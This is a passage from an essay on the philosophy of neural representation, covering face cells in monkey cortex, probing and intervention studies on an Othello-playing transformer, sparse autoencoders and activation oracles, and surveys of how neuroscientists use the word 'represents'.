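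Some early findings did not fit the label. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, James Haxby and colleagues could decode information about faces from the surrounding cortex even when they left out the fusiform face area. Some face cells also responded to apples and clocks, which are round. If the cells represent faces, these responses are false alarms.

The weighted sum that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study found in each cell amounts to measuring how far a face lies along one direction, or axis, in a 50-dimensional space. Two faces can therefore look very different and produce the same response, if they lie equally far along the cell's axis. Chang and Tsao generated such faces, and single cells did respond to them identically. This counted against the older idea that each cell stands for a particular person's face.

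For someone who had called a cell a "face cell", this change narrowed the possible causes of its firing. A burst had meant only that some face was present, but a given firing rate now meant a face at a certain distance along a certain axis. The change also required new concepts, because most of the axes had no names. But someone who thought the cell stood for one person had to replace her category, since the new one included faces she had excluded.

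Bao and colleagues later extended the axes to other objects in *A Map of Object Space in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* (2020). They used an image-recognition network to describe thousands of possible differences between objects with a small number of dimensions. The two main dimensions ran from animate to inanimate and from stubby to spiky. Cells in the macaque's inferotemporal cortex responded according to an object's position along axes in this space. The face patches were part of a larger map, in the area for objects that look stubby and animate.

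In *The Neural Code for "Face Cells" Is Not Face-Specific* (2023), Vinken and colleagues found that a face cell's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces. They concluded that we understand such a cell better by its direction in a general space of objects than by the picture that excites it most. On this reading, a face cell that responds to an apple is responding to features that apples and faces share, so the response is not an error.

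This second change replaced the label "face" with a new category that includes apples and clocks, which had counted as errors under the old label. The change also involved new concepts, which came partly from an artificial network.

The older label may still be right about part of the response. Shi and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint, *Rapid, Concerted Switching of the Neural Code in Inferotemporal Cortex*, that face cells begin with a code that applies to objects in general. Only when the object is a face, the cells switch within about 20 milliseconds to a code that is better for telling faces apart. An interpreter who averages over the whole response could miss the switch and assign one content to a cell that represents different things at different moments.

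Stimulation gives a similarly mixed result. In *The Effect of Face Patch Microstimulation on Perception of Faces and Objects* (2017), Moeller and colleagues passed a current through face patches while monkeys compared pictures. The current strongly affected how the monkeys perceived faces. It didn't change how they perceived many other objects, but it did change how they perceived apples and cartoon houses. An interpreter who favours "face" as the content can call the effect on apples a side effect of a face system, while one who favours the axes can treat it as part of the system's normal work.

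## Experiments on artificial networks, where every state can be inspected

The researchers who relabelled the face cells had recordings from only a sample of cells in a few monkeys. With an artificial network, a researcher can record every activation, change any of them, and send the same weights to someone who doubts the result. Several groups have done all of this with one small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

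### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times, and a list of moves does not directly record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on such lists to predict the next square in a sequence such as "F5 D6 C3". The input did not include the rules or any description of a board. Each of the network's eight layers produced a vector of 512 numbers for every move.

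After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that open at C5, its error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only use directions in the activation space, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares on the trained network and about 27 per cent on a network with random weights, which still passes on some information about the moves. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent on the trained network but more than 25 per cent on the random one.

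A probe that successfully reads the board from a network's activations might be calculating the board itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, then work out the board using rules of Othello learned in its own training. In that case, the network might contain no representation of the board.

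Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of moves wrongly included or left out from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

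Li and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than the perfect matches that Sutter and colleagues got from untrained language models by adjusting their maps to the outputs. Li and colleagues fitted their probe to the board, and they used the network's predictions to find the representation only when choosing which layers to alter.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same weights with different labels. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe was enough to classify the discs. They intervened by simply adding a direction to the activations in each layer.

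| Labels | Probe | Lowest error | Wrong moves without intervention | Wrong moves after it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 20.4% | not tested | not tested | Li and colleagues |
| black, white, empty | non-linear | 1.7% | 2.68 | 0.12 | Li and colleagues |
| mine, theirs, empty | linear | 0.4% | 2.72 | 0.10 | Nanda and colleagues |

A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much to a linear probe. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then:

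colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the network has one direction for *m* and another for *t*, a linear probe can read either of them but cannot multiply them. A non-linear probe can, so it can work out the colour from the same activations.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions of the board without losing information. For the layer as a whole, then, Nanda and colleagues redescribed a state that Li and colleagues had already read. But the descriptions differ for a single direction, such as the one for "D4 is mine". The activations lie far along this direction if D4 holds a black disc when black is about to move, or a white disc when white is about to move. A reader who labelled the direction "black" would have to count the white-disc cases as errors, so for that direction "mine" is a different category of causes from "black".

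The network did not change between the two studies, so it is more plausible that Nanda and colleagues found a better description of something it was already doing than that they gave the direction its content.

Even "mine" is imprecise, because the network predicts both players' moves and is neither player. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the labels "current" and "opponent" instead. Only the wording changes, since each label still covers the same discs.

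Other reasons to prefer the new labels are better than the simplicity of the probe. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu note in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal. Nanda and colleagues also found that some parts of the network draw information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's. This suggests that the network calculates the board in terms of the current player's discs and the opponent's.

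Nanda and colleagues are cautious about the general lesson, suggesting that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose output is the square of the distance between them. The neuron can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. But the formula for gravity uses distance squared, so a later step could use the neuron's output directly to calculate the force. This favours "distance squared", as the rules of Othello favour "mine", regardless of which description an interpreter finds natural.

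### How much of the board is easy to guess

The linear black-and-white probe is right about nearly 80 per cent of squares, but this is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the board could be predicted without the network. He gave a predictor a summary of each game that included which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago, but not which discs had since changed colour. The predictor got about 80 per cent of squares right, which Garg calls the *floor*. His own linear probe for black and white got only 74.5 per cent right on the same positions.

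To compare probes, Garg divides each one's gain over the floor by the largest gain possible:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The maximum accuracy is 1 because the moves fully determine the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 98.6 per cent accurate and recovered 92 per cent of the available gain. The non-linear probe for black and white recovered only 45 per cent, partly because Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues reported 98.3 per cent accuracy, which would give about 90 per cent by the same formula.

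The main result has held up since 2023 and isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

Researchers still disagree about how the network organises the board. The linear probes use 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues trained a probe with more structure. It has a vector *r* for each square, a vector *f* for each of the three labels, and a matrix *B*, calculated from the activations, that binds squares to labels. The score for a given label on a given square is:

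score = rᵀ B f

This probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy, with just over half as many parameters as the linear probes. Interventions based on it left almost no errors, and the same was true of another version that replaced the square vectors with separate vectors for rows and columns.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the 192 directions may be projections of a richer structure. They recovered the linear probes almost exactly from the weights of a full-sized version of their own probe, but this also means that the full-sized version may be little more than a rewriting of them. All three probes give the same reading of each square, so they differ in the structure of the vehicle, not its content. The tests so far do not show whether the network has a single vector for D4 or combines one for D with one for 4.

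### Where the board stops explaining the moves

If the network first computed the board state and then used it to compute legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often reverses in the second half of the game. Few empty squares remain by then, and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so the network may be using a cruder method. Yet altering the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task.

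Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and the best non-linear probe read the board from it with an error of 9.4 per cent. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a network trained on such games may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both openings lead to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. They did not find this in the network trained on random games.

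A probe can therefore decode the board position from activations that also depend on the moves that led to it. "D4 is mine" could accurately describe one of the championship network's states, but it would be of little help in predicting what the network does next.

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of the game in the network trained on random games. They gave it sequences containing an illegal move and trained linear probes to detect the violation. The probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished between three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and moving out of turn.

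Any one of these directions could represent either illegality or novelty. Every game in the training data was legal, so an illegal move was also unlike anything the network was trained on, and the probe would work equally well in either case. Distinguishing the kinds of violation doesn't rule out novelty, because information about the board would be enough to sort unfamiliar moves into kinds.

The copy that Li and colleagues trained without C5 openings could help decide between the labels "illegal" and "unfamiliar", since opening at C5 is legal but would be new to it. If the corresponding direction in that network responded to a C5 opening, "unfamiliar" would be the better label. Cao and colleagues leave interventions on these directions to future work.

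### Three accounts of one calculation

The interpretations of the Othello network are mostly compatible. In a simpler case, two groups of researchers studied the same kind of network and described seemingly different algorithms.

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this system the group S5. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to name that single rearrangement when given the other two. There are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, so anyone can check all of them.

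In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that turns each rearrangement into a matrix, so that combining two rearrangements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. (A "representation" here is a set of matrices and has nothing to do with content.) On their account, the network converts its inputs into matrices, multiplies them and converts the result back. In one network trained on S5, the matrices they identified accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the weights that encode the inputs, but only 59 per cent of the variation in the output scores.

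Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found units that sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. The simplest units sort them by whether they take an even or odd number of swaps. In one such unit, an even left input contributes 1 and an odd one −1, and the signs are reversed for the right input. The unit outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative.

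| Left input | Right input | Sum | Unit's output | Combined rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −2 | 0 | odd |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | even |

The answer must be odd when this unit fires, but it could be odd or even when the unit does not fire, so the network needs a second unit to cover the third row.

Other units sort rearrangements by where a particular object ends up. In a typical one, the contributions from the two inputs cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement puts, for example, object 1 in place 5, so if the unit fires, object 1 is somewhere else. There are 25 pairs of an object and a place, which together are enough to identify any of the 120 answers. On this account, the network finds the answer by elimination instead of by multiplying matrices.

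Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. For rearrangements of four objects, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix moves the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. Multiplying the matrices and keeping track of where the objects go are then two descriptions of the same process. Wu and colleagues also found that the network's score for a candidate answer *z*, given the inputs *x* and *y*, depends approximately on a single quantity:

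x⁻¹ z y⁻¹

Here x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *x*. If *z* is the right answer, undoing both inputs leaves every object where it started.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a proof about the network's accuracy. They used the explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculated, for each pair of inputs, the margin by which it scored the right answer above the others. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin was larger than the possible difference, the real network had to be right about that pair. The method gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy even if the explanation is wrong, though a bad explanation will give a minimum near zero.

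The researchers' explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on S5, and the check ran three times faster than trying every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

Passing this test is harder than matching the effects of interventions, because anything an explanation leaves out increases the possible difference between the real network and the idealised one. The test therefore comes close to requiring what Méloux and colleagues wanted, an explanation that accounts for every state of the network. But more than half of the networks did not reach the 95 per cent guarantee. Wu and colleagues also had to turn their rivals' explanations into proofs themselves, and someone else might have written better proofs. Even a tight guarantee does not show that an explanation is the only good one.

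The result suggests that the two earlier accounts were incomplete but compatible. A unit that fires only when object 1 is not in place 5 can also help multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues nonetheless concluded from the disagreement that, even in a setting this simple, it is very difficult to do such research and be confident of the conclusions.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can only find what somebody has decided to look for. Researchers developed the *sparse autoencoder* partly to avoid this limitation. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of directions from a long list:

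activations ≈ a1 × d1 + a2 × d2 + … + an × dn

The list contains more directions than the layer has units, but training keeps most of the amounts a1 to an at zero for any given input. Researchers call the directions *features*. Nobody specifies what they should mean, so a person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The Othello network is a useful test because researchers already know what to expect. In 2024 Robert Huben and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board, although linear probes could read almost the whole board. Cao and colleagues cite later work in which autoencoders did recover board states, so the early result may reflect the particular autoencoders used more than the method itself.

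Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of autoencoder at detecting illegal moves. Their detector used the distance between the network's activations on successive moves. When applied to the original activations, it scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best autoencoder raised this to 75 per cent, but only some of the eight improved on the original activations. The choice of autoencoder therefore affects what an interpreter finds.

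The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers they started from. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only about 30 per cent were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

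The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features, *splitting* and *absorption*. Splitting occurs when one feature breaks into several narrower ones, as when "dog" becomes "large dog" and "small dog". In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature that fires for most dogs might not fire for poodles because another feature already does.

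Absorption makes the general feature hard to label. The feature doesn't activate on poodles, which is an error if it means "dog" but not if it means "dog other than a poodle". Since the general feature and the poodle feature work together to rebuild the activations, assigning contents to them one at a time would be misleading.

The instability of autoencoder features is a good reason not to treat one autoencoder's list as the set of features the network itself uses. But instability alone does not show that the activations lack determinate content, since two surveyors can divide the same land into different plots and both describe it accurately.

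A more basic problem is that a feature with a clear label may reflect the input rather than anything the model has learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well on automated ratings of interpretability as those from trained models. This is probably because random weights still pass on much of the structure of the text, as the random Othello network passed on information about moves.

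### Readers that answer in plain language

Researchers can also train a language model to describe activations directly. In the LatentQA method, the model receives another model's activations in place of some of its input words and answers questions about those activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a varied mixture of tasks and called them *activation oracles*.

The answers are fluent, but so were the sentences and pictures that generative models produced from brain scans. Suppose a model has just processed the words "the capital of France". A second model reading its activations might detect only the topic and could then add "Paris" from its own knowledge, even if the first model had never learned the answer.

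*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes two ways to check for this. The simpler one is to give the reader the original text without the activations. Readers could succeed this way on tests used in earlier studies, so those tests could not show that the activations had contributed anything. The other is to use cases in which the reader and the model it describes have different knowledge. In those cases, the descriptions often reflected what the reader knew.

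Karvonen and colleagues found evidence that activation oracles can do better. They tested the oracles on models that had learned new information, such as facts about a person, through extra training. The oracles could recover some of this information even when it did not appear in the text, although they had never trained on activations from models modified in this way. They could only have got this information from the activations.

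This control shows where the information came from, but not what the model does with it. Showing that would take an intervention like those on the Othello board. What an oracle's answers can reveal also depends on the questions. Asked about the colour of the disc on D4, an oracle might correctly answer "black", but this wouldn't show whether the network uses "black" or "mine".

### What full access removes and what it leaves

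Researchers can inspect every state of an artificial network, so their work isn't limited by unrecorded cells or pooled signals, as work on brains is. They can also settle some disputes by going back to the same system. This isn't possible for the 1959 experiments on frogs, since the original animals are gone, but Garg could test a claim from 2022 on the original weights.

The training history is often available too, which is a large advantage for theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, where content depends on history. Philosophers have to infer what helped the frog's ancestors survive, but Li and colleagues know how they generated the games and exactly what the training rewarded.

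Being able to inspect every state doesn't tell researchers which hypothesis to test. In 2022, researchers studying a network trained on Othello moves had access to all the activations they needed, but they trained their probes to classify discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked much better when discs were classified as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Barez and colleagues still list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

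Intervening on the network's states cannot show which label is correct when several fit everything the network does. A program generated the 20 million random Othello games, so there were no physical discs for the states to represent. One reader might say that a state represents a disc on an abstract board, and another that it represents only a condition on which moves can legally follow. Both would expect the same result from every intervention, because in this task the board matters only through the moves it allows.

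The training history does not clearly favour either reader. Training rewarded the network for predicting moves, and tracking the board was a means to that end. Someone who assigns content by what the rest of the network needs, as Millikan does for the frog, could choose the condition on later moves, while someone who follows Neander and looks at what the state responds to could choose the disc.

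## What scientists mean when they say "represents"

Several arguments about content rely on how neuroscientists talk. Egan, like Hacohen and Vishne, appeals to scientific practice in arguing that the researcher helps determine content, and Heemskerk appeals to it against her. These arguments work best if neuroscientists mean something fairly definite by "represents". In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, the philosophers Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to find out whether they do.

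### Faces, houses and six descriptions

Favela and Machery described made-up experiments and asked scientists whether the word applied to the results, rather than asking them to define it. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, they excluded those who could not say what the survey was about, those who gave the same number throughout, and those who were not at least graduate students. They analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

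Every respondent read about four experiments, in random order, with pictures of the stimuli and the recordings. In one, people looked at alternating images of faces and houses while a microelectrode recorded from single neurons in the fusiform face area. Respondents then rated six descriptions of the brain's response, from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three descriptions implied that the response had content ("represents", "is about" and "identifies" the stimulus), two were causal ("responds to" and "processes"), and the last was "carries information".

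| Experiment | What respondents read | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | either a single neuron or a whole brain area responded to faces | no clear difference |
| 2 | an area responded either to faces alone or to faces and houses | psychologists agreed more if it responded to faces alone, but there was no clear difference for neuroscientists |
| 3 | an area's response either just correlated with faces or also fed into a wider network | no difference found |
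| 4 | an area that responds to faces responded once to a house | neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

In the first three experiments, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information". Their average answer for "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers also clustered around the middle rather than splitting between supporters and opponents of the word. Yet when asked later in the survey whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority in all three disciplines said yes. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery conclude that scientists are committed to representations but do not really know what the word means.

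### Unclear or just cautious?

The 2023 article calls the concept imprecise. In a *Precis* of the article, Favela and Machery (2024) go further and call it *unclear*, because scientists seem to have few commitments about what a state must be like to count as a representation. They also call it *confused*, because scientists seem to use one word for both representations and natural signs such as smoke, which cannot misrepresent anything. Someone who refuses to say that brain activity misrepresents may be treating it as a natural sign.

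The survey gives more support for calling scientists' use of "represents" unclear than for calling it confused. The descriptions were short, so respondents who chose the middle of the scale may have wanted more information. But the third experiment added some information about what the rest of the brain does with the response, which philosophers usually ask for, and this made no detectable difference to the use of "represents".

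The result on misrepresentation surprised Favela and Machery, who had predicted that scientists would be willing to ascribe errors, but it has several innocent explanations. A reader of the *Precis* suggested that scientists may want to know a lot about what a brain area is doing before they say it has made a mistake. Favela and Machery conceded that their data cannot exclude this, but replied that the fusiform face area is well known for its role in processing faces, so responding to a house does not seem to be what it should do. However, researchers still disagree about what that area is for, and some of the "face cells" in monkeys respond to features that faces share with other objects. Someone who thinks the area tracks such features has no reason to call its response to a house an error.

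The reluctance also extended beyond the word "misrepresents". The choice of description accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers in each of the first three experiments, but only 2 per cent in the fourth. Respondents were generally unwilling to say that the brain had failed to do what it is meant to do. This looks more like caution about blaming the brain than confusion between representations and signs.

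### Reform it, drop it or leave it alone

Favela and Machery think imprecision causes problems. For example, parts of the brain that control movement sometimes become active when people think about the meaning of a word. Some researchers take this activity to be part of how the brain represents the concept, while others call it a side effect. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can resolve the dispute without a clearer idea of what a representation is.

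In 2023 they offered two remedies and did not choose between them. Scientists could reform the concept by specifying how a representation must depend on what it represents and how the brain must use it, or eliminate the concept and describe their results in the causal and informational terms that respondents already accepted. By 2024 they doubted both remedies, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and the word is too widespread to remove. They added a third option, accepting the imprecision. Biologists in different fields use "gene" loosely, for example, and this may help them talk to one another.

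In a commentary published under the same title as the survey, Richmond (2023) objected that neither reform nor elimination follows from the data. The survey tested whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and non-representations, but a concept can be useful without sorting anything. Engineers model traffic with the equations of fluid mechanics, but they would give odd answers if asked whether traffic is a fluid. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond gives the example of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Describing one of its parts as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion helps researchers use what they know about the moon to model how the part works.

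This is a good defence of the word, but it weakens the word as evidence about content. If the use of "represents" can be justified in the same way as the use of "fluid" in the study of traffic, then the success of a theory in which a cell "represents" faces does not show that the cell has faces as its content.

Others defended or attacked the word in a discussion led by the neuroscientist Paul Middlebrooks (*What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, 2025). Egan argued that neuroscientists have a causal or informational relation in mind and say "represents" for practical reasons. The word lets them describe a state as accurate or inaccurate, which connects the mechanism to the success it is supposed to explain, such as picking up a cup without knocking it over. Machery replied that survey respondents readily accepted "responds to" but hesitated over "represents",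 so the two can't mean the same thing to them. He also pointed out that neuroscientists who model perception as optimal inference assess particular steps for accuracy. If so, some neuroscientists use a notion of error, regardless of how they answer surveys.

The neuroscientist John Krakauer suspected that the survey had caused the hesitation by making people notice a distinction they ignore in their daily work. He suggested that researchers' use of the word depends more on the topic than on the evidence. Charles Sherrington seldom called anything a representation in his work on the stretch reflex in the spinal cord, but researchers who find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex use the word freely. Machery thought that an analysis of published texts could test this and avoid the problem with questionnaires.

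Krakauer wants to reserve "representation" for the mental kind, such as the thoughts and memories that Alzheimer's disease destroys, and he doubts that information in neurons will explain them. In the abstract of his published reply, he calls tolerance of imprecision "a sad fate" for such an important concept. Rosa Cao, a philosopher trained in neuroscience, would let neuroscientists keep the word as long as nobody treats it as an explanation of mental representation. She worries about philosophers who read that neurons represent things and conclude that science has vindicated talk of mental contents. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa are more tolerant of ambiguity. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, they argue that it leaves neuroscientists with more options while nobody knows what a finished explanation of cognition will look like.

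### Information, usability and use

Perhaps scientists hesitate over "represents" because the word has several uses. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) group its uses by neuroscientists, cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers into three levels. They do not rank the levels, because each suits different research.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | When it misrepresents | The frog's firing |
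|---|---|---|---|
| 1, information | it depends statistically on something | never | represents flies, pellets and retinal images alike |
| 2, usable information | its information is relevant to a goal, in a format that some reader could use, or both | when it does not suit the assumed goal or reader | represents food, if the assumed goal is eating |
| 3, used information | it affects later processing or behaviour | when it leads the system into a mistake | helps to cause the snap, but may mean "food" or "small moving thing" |

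At Level 1, a person's heart rate represents her excitement, and any layer of an artificial network represents the network's input. The retina likewise represents which object someone is looking at, because its activity carries that information. At Level 2, the retina usually does not represent the object's identity, because only a very complicated decoder could extract it from the retina's activity. Later visual areas reorganise the signal so that a linear decoder can extract the identity. By the data-processing inequality, those areas cannot add information about the object, but they can make more of the information usable.

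Prism glasses show why a representation can't be wrong at Level 1. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup. Her visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position as before, so nothing has gone wrong at Level 1. At Level 3, researchers can look for the internal state that sent her hand the wrong way, or for a later part of the brain that misused an accurate signal.

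Level 2 allows for error by assuming a goal. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. At Level 1, the activity this causes in the fusiform face area might represent "face or socket". At Level 2, if the area's task is to find people, the activity misrepresents the socket as a face. But this solves the disjunction problem only if something makes finding people the right task, and Baker and colleagues say that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about tasks. Level 3 adds evidence about causes, such as the finding that stimulating MT changes a monkey's judgements of motion. The decoder's dictum is, in effect, a leap from Level 2 to Level 3. Baker and colleagues accept that even causal evidence may leave the content open, as with the frog.

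At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues explained the levels to visitors at their poster and asked each to put a sticker on a grid, with one axis for the level at which they think about representations and the other for the level at which they use the word in publications. The answers varied widely, but nobody claimed to use a higher level in publications than in their own thinking. Baker and colleagues call the poll informal and preliminary, and the visitors had chosen to stop at a poster about representation and had just heard the levels explained. Still, the result fits the common observation that evidence of a correlation is easier to publish than evidence of use.

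The answers in the earlier survey did not divide into camps, as we might expect if each scientist firmly held one of the three notions. Scientists with the Level 1 notion should have accepted "represents" as readily as "carries information", and those with the Level 3 notion should have responded to being told that a wider network receives the signal, but neither pattern appeared in the averages. The description of the network may have had too little detail to count as evidence of use. If it had enough detail, many scientists probably have no settled notion and adopt whichever one suits the study they are considering.

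The survey provides little evidence about how AI researchers use the word, because Favela and Machery could not recruit as broad a sample as they had planned. Baker and colleagues find the Level 1 notion fairly common in machine learning, although researchers trying to explain the behaviour of large models increasingly use Level 3 methods. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the AI notion differs from the cognitive science notion in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use. A neuroscientist and an engineer who both say that a layer "represents" edges may therefore be making different claims.

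### From usage to content

This variety weakens Hacohen and Vishne's argument. They need representation to be exclusive, but at Level 1 a state can represent both motion and colour without conflict, and nobody's focus has to single out one of them. If neuroscientists often mean representation in this sense, their practice does not support the exclusive notion. Egan's view fits loose usage better, since she expects labels to vary with researchers' interests. But usage would also be loose if the contents were there to be found and scientists had not yet worked out what they were looking for.

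Those who think that readers discover content have the same problem. They might cite the thousands of papers that report what some cell or region represents, but many of those reports may mean only that activity correlates with a stimulus, which an interpretivist can accept. This is less of a problem for Heemskerk, because his limits on content concern what cells can register and what later areas can recover, whatever scientists call it.

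Baker and colleagues come closest to giving the reader a role when they discuss who uses a representation. A security system could identify people by their brain waves, treating each person's pattern as a signature regardless of what it meant in the brain. Baker and colleagues say the content can change with such an outside user's goals. This seems right about the pattern's content for the security system, but the brain goes on using its activity as before. They add that neuroscientists usually want to know how a state serves the animal rather than the researcher.

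No survey of how scientists use "represents" could show whether content depends on an interpreter. In the discussion that Middlebrooks led, Cao mentioned temperature as a concept that scientists improved by working with it, and Machery added that, according to Hasok Chang, this took hundreds of years. Some things were hotter than others throughout that time, even though scientists were unclear about temperature for much of it. Agreement would not settle the question either. If every neuroscientist said that the frog's neural firing means "fly", they might have discovered its content, made the same mistake, or adopted a convention.

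How scientists use "represents" matters more to a version of interpretivism in which the ideal interpreter works as neuroscientists do, but with all the evidence and no errors of reasoning. Her standards would then come from their practice. If that practice does not determine whether an unused correlation is a representation, or whether an area's response to a house is an error, more evidence and better reasoning would not settle the question. Somebody would first have to decide which of the three notions she should apply.

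## Why a complete reading may stay hypothetical

A complete reading of a brain or a network would assign the right content to every state that represents something, and identify where the facts leave the content open. Such a reading is hypothetical because the ideal interpreter who could produce it exists only in a thought experiment. Nobody has all the physical facts about even a single frog. The partial readings that scientists publish are hypothetical in the more ordinary sense that new data or a better idea could overturn them. "Face cell" was one such hypothesis, and so was the idea that the Othello network tracks black and white discs.

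A hypothesis may still be correct, and researchers can put parts of a reading beyond reasonable doubt. For example, they can establish the accuracy of a small network, such as the one that combines rearrangements of five objects, by trying every input. Claims about what its hidden units represent remain conjectures even after that test.

### How much of a brain researchers can record

The human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them, according to Gawrylewski in *The brain, solved*. The largest wiring map by number of neurons covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the map, which Google made with the research institute HHMI Janelia, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*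 reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and that the work took about ten years.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a data set that maps half a billion synapses in the visual cortex of one mouse. It also includes recordings of neural activity made while the mouse watched videos and artificial patterns. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the recordings came from 14 scans, which picked up 115,372 units representing an estimated 75,909 different neurons.

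| What researchers captured | Amount | How many times more a human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| wiring of a male fly, 2026 | 166,000 neurons | about 500,000 |
| wiring of part of a mouse's cortex, 2025 | 500 million synapses | about 200,000 |
| activity in the same mouse, all scans | 76,000 neurons | about 1.1 million |
| activity in the same mouse, average scan | 8,200 units | about 10 million |

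The last row matters because interpreting joint activity, as in the example of two neurons that mix X and Y, requires firing rates from the same moment. If one neuron appears only in Monday's scan and the other only in Tuesday's, the interpreter can learn how each usually responds, but she can't add their rates at any given moment.

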